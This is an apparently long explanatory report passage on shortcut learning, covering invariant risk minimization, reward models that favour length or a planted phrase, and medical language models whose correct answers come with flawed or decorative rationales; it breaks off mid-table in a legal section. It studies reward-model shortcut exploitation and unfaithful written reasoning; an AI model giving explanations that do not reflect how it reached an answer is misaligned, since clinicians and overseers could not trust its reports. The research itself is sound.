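The main test used artificial patients with five features. Two were causes of the disease, and the third was a symptom of it. The fourth was an artifact that predicted the disease in the training data but was noise in the test data. The fifth was noise in both. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged patients who have the disease with the share of diseased patients who get flagged. A perfect score is 1.

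| Model | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Linear model, accepted features only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Linear model with the causal penalty | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Small neural network | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network with the causal penalty | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| CASTLE, an earlier causal regularizer | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The penalty narrowed the gap between the neural network's training and test scores, but only by lowering the training score. However, an attribution tool showed that the network with the penalty relied most on the two causes, whereas a network with the usual regularization relied most on the artifact and the symptom.

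Better reasons did not improve accuracy because the training penalized the use of the symptom, the network's most dependable predictor. The graph excludes the symptom because it is an effect of the disease. But in the equations behind the data, the disease shifts the symptom so strongly that a rule based on the symptom alone would be right about 98% of the time, in both the training and test data.

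This matters for diagnosis in general. Cloudy patches in the lungs are also an effect of the disease, and a penalty on everything that isn't a cause would discourage a network from looking at them. Causal penalties make more sense for predicting who will become ill than for recognizing who is ill now. (Even then, a cause may not be a justification, as "Writing down the reasons a model must use" explains.)

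Bhasker and colleagues showed a similar trade-off in detecting high blood pressure, using 100 cases from ALARM, a standard simulated model of patient monitoring. With λ = 1, the network relied mainly on the two true causes, the heart's output and the resistance of the blood vessels, but its F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a network with the usual regularization. With λ = 0.01, it also used easier predictors, such as heart rate, and scored 0.67.

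The only real data came from 500 patients in SUPPORT, a study of hospital patients, and was used to predict deaths in the hospital. With λ = 0.01, the network was about as accurate as the others. It gave more importance to the patient's type of disease and to how long the patient had been in the hospital at the start of the study, which the researchers regard as stand-ins for how ill the patient was. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these patients, and the test patients came from the same study, so the experiment can't show that the model would work as well elsewhere.

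The method's mask is designed to include such stand-ins, which don't cause the outcome but share a hidden cause with it, because they improve accuracy. Suppose that very ill patients are more likely to get pneumonia and also more likely to be X-rayed with a portable scanner at the bedside. If the data lacks a measure of how ill each patient was, the mask could include the type of scanner as a stand-in and leave out the cloudy patches.

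Bhasker's team justifies the mask by assuming that the relationship between the outcome and the accepted features is the same everywhere. A hospital that uses portable scanners for every patient would break this assumption, and the model would overestimate the risk for all of them, which no one could predict using data from a single hospital.

### Looking for what stays the same across environments

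Comparing data from several hospitals can help reveal a shortcut. Each hospital is an environment, meaning a source of data in which a shortcut may be related to the answer differently than it is elsewhere. Developers often pool and shuffle data from different sources, but Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that this destroys useful information. Suppose 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand in green pastures, and 90% do in photographs from another. The difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

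Their simplest numerical example has a cause x₁, an outcome y that equals x₁ plus noise, and a feature x₂ that equals y plus more noise, so x₂ is an effect of the outcome. The variance of x₁ and of the noise in y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best weights for predicting y are:

| Features used | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
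| Both | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.05, 0.95) |

Only the model that uses the cause alone has the same best weight in both environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this into a training objective. Let Φ be the part of the model that extracts features from the input, w the part that turns those features into an answer, and Rₑ the average error in environment e. Training should

minimize Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ), on condition that w is the best possible choice for Φ in every environment

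A model that extracts nothing would also meet the condition, but its error would be large.

The condition is hard to enforce in a neural network because checking it means solving a separate training problem in each environment. Arjovsky's team therefore uses a penalty, known as IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output f by a number w and measures whether changing w slightly from 1 would reduce the error:

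loss = Σ [Rₑ(f) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w × f) at w = 1)²]

In the example, f = x₁ has a slope of zero in both environments, so its penalty is zero. For f = 0.952x₂, the slope is zero in the first environment, but its square is about 3.3 in the second. If the variances in the two environments were 10 and 10.1 instead of 10 and 20, the squared slope would be only 0.0003. The penalty therefore depends heavily on how much the environments differ.

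The best-known experiment used colored handwritten digits. The network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but the researchers reversed a random 25% of the labels, so a network that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They then colored each digit red or green so that the color matched the label for 80% of the digits in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. In training, color predicted the label better than shape did, much as knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia beyond what the X-rays showed.

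| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

A network trained with IRMv1 on only two environments performed nearly as well as a network given images without color, although nobody had specified that color was the shortcut.

### Why the penalty often fails

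The success depended on well-chosen settings, which Arjovsky and colleagues had found by trying 50 random combinations. *Fishr* (2021) lists them, including a λ of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 training steps for the penalty. As with a gradient penalty, good settings are hard to choose because a model that still uses the shortcut scores better on held-out data from the training environments.

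Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, later tested it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets, using three methods of choosing the settings. Each figure below is an average over the environments used in turn for testing.

| Data used to choose the settings | Colored digits: ordinary | Colored digits: IRM | All seven sets: ordinary | All seven sets: IRM |
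|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a large advantage on colored digits only when data from the test environment was used to choose the settings, and a developer preparing for an unknown hospital doesn't have such data. None of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The ordinary networks benefited from a larger architecture and from training on altered copies of the images, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say the other methods might improve with similar care. Later, *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and outperformed all the recent methods on the same benchmark.

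There are also theoretical reasons for the failures. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied data with some features that are related to the label in the same way everywhere and others that vary with the environment. With linear data and a linear model, IRM recovers the stable features if there are more training environments than varying features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on the varying features, even with unlimited data from each environment. Five hospitals might easily differ in more than five ways, such as their scanners, markers, patient positions and image processing.

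"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that, for neural networks and other nonlinear models, there is a flawed solution that gives nearly the same answers as the correct model in the training environments and does almost as well on the IRM penalty. In environments that differ enough from those, it behaves like a model from ordinary training, and its accuracy falls to almost zero if the varying features reverse their relationship with the label. The proof doesn't show that training will find this solution, but it does show that the penalty does little to prevent it.

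Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, identified a simpler weakness in IRMv1. They proved that if the total training error is at most δ, the squared slope that IRMv1 penalizes is at most 2Lδ in every training environment, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. A model that makes almost no errors can't gain much by rescaling its output, so its penalty is small whichever features it relies on. In the original two-feature example, a model that relies only on the shortcut has zero error and therefore zero penalty. Large neural networks are especially vulnerable because they can often fit their training data almost perfectly.

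Their experiments also show how similar environments weaken the method. They generated data with five causal features, whose correct weights were all 1, and five shortcuts, whose correct weights were all 0. A single number set the spread of the features in each environment. The table gives the average squared errors in the weights that IRMv1 learned:

| Spread in the two environments | Error in causal weights | Error in shortcut weights |
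|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 |

A model that ignored the causal features would have an error of 1 in the middle column, so IRMv1 did worse than that in the last case. Yoshida and Slavakis proposed a stricter penalty, which squares the slope for each example before averaging and puts extra weight on the worst environment. It cut the errors in the middle column to 0.22, 0.22 and 1.01, so in the hardest case the model still did no better than one that ignored the causal features.

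IRMv1 beat ordinary training by 34 points on colored digits and 46 points on colored clothing, two image sets where researchers had planted color as a shortcut whose strength changed between environments. It was 1.2 points worse on PACS and 0.7 points better on VLCS, two image sets without planted colors.

### When a shortcut is stable and the required reason is not

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) assumes that shortcuts vary between the training environments and that the required reason stays the same, but either assumption can be false. For example, a chest tube, which is used to treat a collapsed lung, may predict the condition about equally well at every hospital. A network that relied on the tube could then satisfy IRM perfectly and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. Adding more hospitals wouldn't help unless one of them treated patients differently.

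The required reason can predict a disease better in one place than another because the disease is more common there. Suppose cloudy patches appear in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it, at every hospital. At the rates of pneumonia in Zech and colleagues' data (34.2% and 1.2%), a patient with cloudy patches would have an 81% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 9% chance at the NIH. By IRM's standard, the patches are not a stable feature, so the penalty would push the network away from them. Developers could avoid this by sampling the images so that pneumonia is equally common in each environment, but they would have to know that the difference in rates was not important.

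IRM can also fail because of how the environments are chosen. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested two ways of splitting another set of colored digits into environments. The first used four environments, and each label had a single fixed color within each environment. The second used two environments that mixed the colors in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either split, although a network trained on grayscale images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the original experiment by making color the stable feature and shape the unstable one, and IRMv1 failed most clearly in that version.

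(Another approach is to remove suspected confounders from the data, which "Legal reasons behind a correctly predicted judgment" covers for court cases.)

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Developers who can alter examples can vary a shortcut themselves. A counterfactual pair is two examples that differ only in one chosen attribute, and training on such pairs can teach a model whether that attribute matters. Srivastava and colleagues apply this to reward models, which often learn to prefer long or neatly formatted answers. Their method, Crome, uses the two kinds of pairs described earlier. One kind pairs an answer with a version that is better or worse on one attribute. The other pairs two answers that should tie because neither relates to the question.

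If Δ is the difference between the scores of the better and worse answers, the loss for the first kind of pair is −log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). It falls as the better answer pulls ahead. The loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points in either direction.

The two-weight model shows why the ties are needed. Let x₁ be an answer's accuracy and x₂ its length, and suppose that correcting an answer raises both by one unit. Then Δ = w₁ + w₂, and a reward model can rank the two versions correctly using length alone. When the same two versions are paired with an unrelated question, neither is an accurate answer, so they differ only in length. Then Δ = w₂, and training on the tie pushes w₂ to zero.

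This works only if the reward model treats length the same way for relevant and irrelevant answers. A more flexible model could learn to reward length only in relevant answers. It would then score every tie correctly but still favor the longer of two relevant answers.

The researchers trained several reward models on about the same footing and compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method of adding altered training data. These are the results for one model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers:

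| Training | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome beat RRM on safety and reasoning in all six combinations of base model and scoring method. It did worse than RRM on chat in five of the six and on difficult chat in three.

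A second benchmark, reWordBench, makes changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text or code. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, though its training had not deliberately included any of them. Crome was more accurate overall than RRM but only slightly less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM.

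Reward models also have to pick the best of many answers, which gives unusual shortcuts more chances to affect the choice. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice above RRM's 45% of the time and below it 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. With four answers, the figures were 28% and 14%.

Crome rests on the assumption that an answer's true quality depends only on the attributes the language model lists. If the list included a confident tone, the pairs would train the reward model to score confident answers higher. The mathematical argument for the method also requires that a rewrite change only one attribute, which Srivastava's team acknowledges is only approximately true. For instance, paraphrasing an answer to create a tie can accidentally change its quality. The choice of language model seems to matter less. Crome still beat RRM on RewardBench, by 85.2% to 82.5%,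 when the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the pairs.

### Separating causes inside the reward model

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, don't use altered answers. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Four pressures shape the split:

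- The reward depends only on the causal part, which must predict people's preferences.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal part can carry.
- A second network tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make it fail.
- The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original description.

CausalRM was more accurate than the best of three alternatives by 1.8 points on familiar kinds of mathematics problems and by 2.6 points on unfamiliar ones. For conversations, the gains were 1.2 and 1.6 points respectively. The team then trained language models with the reward models. On the familiar mathematics problems, the one trained with CausalRM got 74.0% of the final answers right, compared with 67.8% for an ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative.

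In the most relevant experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they did this independently for each answer, a model that looked only for the phrase, and guessed when both answers or neither had it, would choose correctly 80% of the time. The ordinary reward model chose correctly 70.6% of the time on unaltered conversations, so training strongly favored the shortcut. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of both preferred and rejected answers.

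| Reward model | Accuracy with the phrase | Change from training and testing on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| InfoRM, which limits information but does not split it | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

This is a good result, but the training objective doesn't explain it. The objective identifies causes only by how well they predict people's preferences, and the planted phrase predicted them very well, so by that criterion it belongs in the causal part. InfoRM's findings suggest that limiting the information accounts for much of the result, though it is not obvious why such a limit would exclude a short, simple phrase.

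Yang and colleagues in effect assume that whatever best predicts the labels within the limit is what makes an answer good. This assumption is false in the two-feature example. If accuracy and length always go together in the training data, the causal part could represent either one and satisfy the objective equally well.

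## Clinical reasoning behind a correct diagnosis

The models described so far for chest X-rays, heart failure and skin cancer give predictions without written reasons. A language model can also write out an argument for its diagnosis, which a doctor can check line by line. Physicians who have done this found that many correct answers came with faulty arguments.

### Flawed rationales for correct answers

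*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested an early image-reading OpenAI model on 207 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each question shows a clinical image and offers five answer choices. The model chose correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up and 95.2% for those who could.

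The model wrote its rationale in three parts, and a physician from the relevant specialty marked each part. The rationale was flawed for 35.5% of the correct answers. The image description was flawed for 27.2% of correct answers, the reasoning for 12.4%, and the medical knowledge for 8.9%. In one case the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions, seen at different angles, had the same cause.

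Only one physician marked each question, except for 34 that several physicians marked. On those 34, their agreement about the image descriptions was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so weaker raters may have missed some, and the true rate could be higher than 35.5%.

Misread images were still the main problem in a newer model, GPT-5. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) used a language model to judge the individual steps of GPT-5's reasoning. In the cases that GPT-5 answered correctly, 84.8% of 3,903 steps were factually right, as were 95.9% of the critical steps. Errors in reading images affected 63% of the wrong steps. These figures count steps rather than answers, so they don't show whether GPT-5 did better than the older model. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health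 AI* (2025) describes a more extreme failure, in which models chose the right answer without receiving the image and described findings they could not have seen.

Training can raise a model's accuracy while making its reasoning worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the written reasoning of a much stronger one, DeepSeek-V3.2. They tested it on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and had a third model judge each step of its reasoning.

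| Measure | Before imitation | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, by majority vote of 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| The same, on questions that both versions got right | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| Errors found by a clinician in a blind check of 150 steps | 27.4% | 40.7% |

The clinician's sample also included steps by DeepSeek, which had an error rate of 2.4%. Most of the newly correct answers came from questions where the right option had already been the model's second most common choice. Imitation had mainly changed which of the model's usual answers won the vote. It had also taught the model to write like an expert without giving it an expert's knowledge. The training did less harm to larger models, and Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, made fewer errors after it. The exact error rates depend on the judge, but every judge that Jiang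 and colleagues tried found an increase.

Exam questions also present all the findings at once, whereas a doctor revises a diagnosis as results arrive. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits 1,238 MedQA cases into 3,078 problems that add findings step by step. At each step, the model is given the findings so far and the reference impressions (suspected diagnoses) from earlier steps, and must give the next impression. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with an F1 score of 0.72 out of 1, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.53. Some of the lost points reflect a different level of detail. For example, naming a specific lung disease did not count as a match when the reference said only "respiratory disorder".

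When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier impressions, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and it did not recover in any of the 275 cases where it had gone wrong. Choi and colleagues' explanation, that errors carry over from step to step, can't be complete, because the score had already fallen by 0.52 at the first step, where there is no earlier impression to build on. In another test, they replaced the latest reference impression with a misleading one, and o3-mini's score fell by at most 0.05.

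Even a medically sound rationale may have played no part in producing the answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) made small clinical changes to exam questions, such as turning "acute" mountain sickness into "chronic". One model kept reasoning about the acute form and recommended the same drug. In 72.9% of such tests on models whose reasoning the team could read, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not mention the change. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians found it still defensible in 98.5% of 197 altered questions. It is more worrying that the reasoning did not mention the change, although some changes, such as a new age, may have been irrelevant to the question.

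Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, removed the clinical concepts that a model had cited from each question, one at a time. The answer changed in only 23.3% of cases, and less often when it had been correct (21.2%) than when it had been wrong (39.8%). This is weaker evidence than it seems that models don't rely on the concepts they cite, because a well-supported diagnosis should survive the loss of one finding, and a model that answers wrongly may be so unsure that any edit changes its answer.

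### Guidelines turned into programs

Clinical guidelines pair conditions with recommendations, so they are a natural source of explicit rules. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn recommendations from US guidelines into decision trees and then into short Python programs. A made-up recommendation might be that patients with poor kidney function should not get a certain drug, and that other patients should get half the dose if they are 65 or older and the full dose if they are younger. Given a patient's kidney function and age, the program would return no drug, half the dose or the full dose. Developers can use such programs to label any number of invented patients.

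The programs also supply counterfactual questions. For example, a question might say that a 70-year-old got half the dose, without mentioning the patient's kidneys, and ask what the same patient should get at 50. The model has to infer that the kidneys work well enough, since the patient got the drug at all. It then changes the age, keeps everything else the same, and answers "the full dose". Shen and colleagues kept only the changes that altered the recommendation, so a model could wrongly learn from these questions that every change matters.

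Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in two stages. The model first learned to imitate explanations that a language model had written from each program's path to its answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions. They also tried a stricter reward for counterfactual questions, which required the model to infer the hidden fact correctly, but the simpler version gave the best overall accuracy. The model therefore learns the required reasons through imitation, and the second stage is outcome supervision.

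Average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 58.8%. Training on the raw text of the guidelines lowered it to 48.5%, and letting the model look up the guidelines raised it only to 54.1%. Rewarding reasoning that a language model judged consistent with the guidelines gave 56.2%. GPT-5.0 still scored much higher, at 65.3%.

Shen and colleagues assessed the reasoning on published cases that include a clinician's own explanation. A language model counted how many of the clinician's steps each rationale contained. The trained model, MedGuideX-9B, recovered 62.77% of them and GPT-5.0 recovered 50.78%, but GPT-5.0 diagnosed more cases correctly on the same benchmark (55.0% versus 41.4%). The measure credits every matching step but doesn't penalize false ones. The comparison is also with GPT-5.0 rather than Qwen3.5-9B before training, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

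Two physicians then compared the two models' rationales without knowing which was which. They used 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, and each physician judged 20, which makes 40 comparisons. Shen and colleagues report the results as percentages with ties left out. Those percentages correspond to the following counts:

| Quality | MedGuideX-9B better | GPT-5.0 better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
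| Faithful to the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete reasoning | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear reasoning | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The reported 85% win rate for faithfulness comes from only 20 comparisons, and the physicians saw no difference in the other 20. The completeness result is much firmer. Because both diagnoses were correct, this is one of the few tests that separate the quality of the reasons from the quality of the answers, but it needs more cases and physicians.

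### Evidence-based medicine as a rubric

Evidence-based medicine has five stages: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess the decision. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) turned these stages into a rubric for models that can search medical texts. One test question asks which metal has built up in a patient with movement problems and colored rings around the corneas. The answer is copper, from Wilson disease. An untrained model failed to appraise the evidence. It found a passage listing other diseases that resemble Wilson disease and concluded that the metal was "probably lead". The trained model relied on a passage that linked the rings directly to copper.

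The team worked with clinicians to write 26 criteria and tried them on 300 sample solutions. Language models merged criteria that overlapped and rewrote those that rarely applied. The procedure also removed any criterion that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of the solutions met. A medical expert then reviewed the remaining 15. Dropping the criteria that almost no solution meets makes the scores more informative, but it could remove criteria for the habits that models most need to learn.

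During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored each step only on the criteria for its stage. For example, it scored a search on the criteria for acquiring evidence, and the final answer on those for assessing the decision. The training compares each step with others taken in similar situations, multiplies the result by 0.05 and adds it to the signal from the final answer. Zhang and colleagues compared this step-level reward with an episode-level reward, which gives the whole solution one process score, so a good search can lose credit if the model later misuses what it found.

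The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3. In the last two columns, the models first imitated solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after imitation | 4B after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Answer and episode-level process reward | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
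| Answer and step-level process reward | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

In the chess and logic experiments, process supervision improved the reasoning but hardly changed the accuracy. Here the step-level reward also raised accuracy, by 6.8 and 4.7 points over the answer-only reward. After imitation, this advantage shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points. The episode-level reward added almost nothing, and after imitation it did slightly worse than the answer-only reward.

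The 4B model also met more of the rubric. Its score for acquiring evidence rose from 30.2 to 53.9 out of 100, and its score for applying evidence rose from 23.3 to 41.4. Its score for assessing its decisions rose from 9.0 to 19.1, which is still poor. The rubric comparison leaves out the models trained on answers alone, so it is unclear how much of this improvement needed a process reward.

Zhang and colleagues next removed the criteria for one stage at a time and retrained the 1.7B model:

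| Stage removed from the reward | Change in that stage's score | Largest drop in another stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | −3.17 | Assess, −4.79 |
| Acquire | −8.28 | Appraise, −5.92 |
| Appraise | −9.35 | Assess, −2.48 |
| Apply | −8.51 | Assess, −1.06 |
| Assess | −8.44 | Appraise, −2.92 |

Each part of the reward mostly improved the stage it scored, but the early stages also affected later ones, as one would expect if a vague question leads to a poor search. The experiment measured rubric scores, not accuracy, so a developer can't use it to determine which stages produced the better answers.

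### Clinicians' reasoning as a reference

Developers can also train a model directly on reasoning that clinicians have written or approved. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on their step-by-step annotations, and its F1 score rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Training it on ordinary long-form reasoning about the same exam questions left the score at 0.43. The score rose because the model proposed fewer wrong diagnoses, though it may also have learned how specific the annotators liked to be. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the annotations for 558 of the cases, and the reviewers left 57.1% of its drafts unchanged.

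Such review takes a lot of expert time. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), 160 physicians spent two months reviewing 362,130 questions with written reasoning and kept 311,088, each approved by at least two clinicians. That is about 3,900 approvals per physician, or 65 a day if they worked every day. Among the items with complete scores, almost none got the full 2 points for the structure of the reasoning; 94.2% got 1 and 5.8% got 0.

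Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, used reference rationales to train models that answer questions about medical images. They had noticed that a mistake near the beginning tends to spoil the rest of the reasoning. When the final answer is wrong, their method multiplies the penalty on an invalid step k, out of K steps, by

exp(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1))

This is about 2.72 for the first step and 1 for the last. Early failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%, and their best model improved from 26.7% to 30.7% on five unfamiliar benchmarks.

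The method helps less with answers that are right for the wrong reasons. If the answer is correct, training doesn't single out the bad steps, although their average score still affects the total reward. The judge also accepts any step that either agrees with the reference rationale or contributes to the correct answer, and merely naming the correct answer counts as contributing.

### How well step checkers find medical errors

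All of these process rewards depend on a judge that can recognize a bad step. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MedPRMBench* to test such judges. They used language models to insert 14 kinds of errors into sound medical reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the errors. The test has 6,500 questions, each with one sound and one corrupted chain of reasoning. One corrupted chain includes a made-up blood test result, relies on it in later steps, and still reaches the correct diagnosis of a tumor.

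The overall score is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting wrong steps and one for recognizing correct steps.

| Checker | Overall score | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model | 39.0 | 85.7% |
| Med-PRM, an earlier medical process reward model | 56.1 | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 57.5 | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on similar errors | 86.6 | 75.7% |

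QwQ-32B caught the most errors because it objected to nearly everything, accepting only 15.9% of the correct steps in the corrupted chains, while the trained checker accepted 95.2%. The trained checker caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 68.8% of errors involving safety checks, 67.2% of false medical facts and 53.4% of errors involving missing prerequisites. An omission is harder to spot than a false statement because every sentence on the page may be correct. More training examples help. Keeping the safety errors in the training data raised the share of them caught by 20 percentage points, but it also caused false alarms on another 1.6% of sound chains.

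Checkers for mathematics are a poor substitute for a medical checker, as the best one caught only 31.7% of the medical errors. Even the trained medical checker was not reliable enough to choose answers by itself. When it picked one of 64 attempts, it did worse than a majority vote in five of six comparisons, though using its scores to weight the votes improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

The errors in this test are artificial, and real ones may be harder to find. The labelling is also a problem, because Zheng and colleagues adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They excluded 1,600 candidate questions whose corrections failed that vote, and some of these may have contained errors that doctors notice and language models miss. The physicians agreed fairly well with each other on whether a step was wrong, with a kappa of 0.69.

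### Whether better reasoning scores mean safer decisions

Most of the scores above come from one language model judging another. This works reasonably well when the judge has an expert's rationale to compare against. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, such a judge had a precision of 0.849 and a recall of 0.839 against expert ratings. One of its mistakes was crediting an idea that the model being judged had considered and later rejected. Judging whether a rationale is faithful is harder. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study of Spanish specialist exams, had two Claude models label GPT-5.2's rationales for correct answers. Agreement between their faithfulness labels had a kappa of only 0.42, and no clinician checked the labels.

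Models can also score well on reasoning while making poor decisions. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in which the model had to request each piece of information. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall on diagnosis, treatment and weighing of alternatives. Yet when the researchers applied a clinical reasoning rubric to 17 of the models, 91.1% of the evaluations passed a proposed threshold for high quality.

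In the last round, the models obtained only 25.7% of the available information and often chose a treatment without the genetic results that should guide it. A model can reason well from the facts it has and still choose the wrong treatment because it did not obtain the others. In *CLExEval*, a study with 5,600 physician annotations, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) found that correct diagnoses often appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer.

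Braitsch and colleagues found that models' rubric scores correlated with their accuracy (0.56). This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking better reasoning with better decisions, but stronger models may do better at both. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the share of available information that a model obtained (0.69).

None of the studies measured whether patients fared better, or doctors made fewer mistakes, when a model's reasoning scored higher. Exam accuracy can't substitute for those measurements, because earlier work found that a leading model's exam results only weakly predicted its results on real cases, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). Researchers could test the effect on doctors directly by giving them advice from equally accurate models whose reasoning differs in quality, and counting how often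 they accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one.

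## Legal reasons behind a correctly predicted judgment

A court has to justify its decision as well as get it right. Article 45 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the European Court of Human Rights to give reasons for its judgments. In the 1992 case Hadjianastassiou v. Greece, the Court held that national courts must also state their grounds clearly enough for people to use any right to appeal. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) points out that a client can sue a lawyer for negligent advice, so a lawyer has to be able to check the basis of a prediction before relying on it.

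Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that help judges apply the law and those that public authorities use to assess benefit claims. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention the model's operative reasons, so an organization might try to comply by giving a plausible reason, whether or not the model used it.

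The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and the trade publication ComplexDiscovery reported that a pending amendment would not change it. That amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is outside Chapter III, so it should have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so people may not be able to rely on the right in Article 86 until December 2027.

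### Irrelevant signals in human rights cases

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights under the Convention. Researchers have trained many models to predict from the facts section of a judgment whether the Court found a violation. Unlike the invented welfare benefit and the part of Dutch tort law described earlier, these cases have no complete list of conditions that determine the outcome. Researchers therefore compare a model's attributions with the paragraphs that a legal expert considers relevant.

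T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found several signals in a widely used dataset that predict the outcome but have no legal bearing on it:

| Signal in the training cases | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
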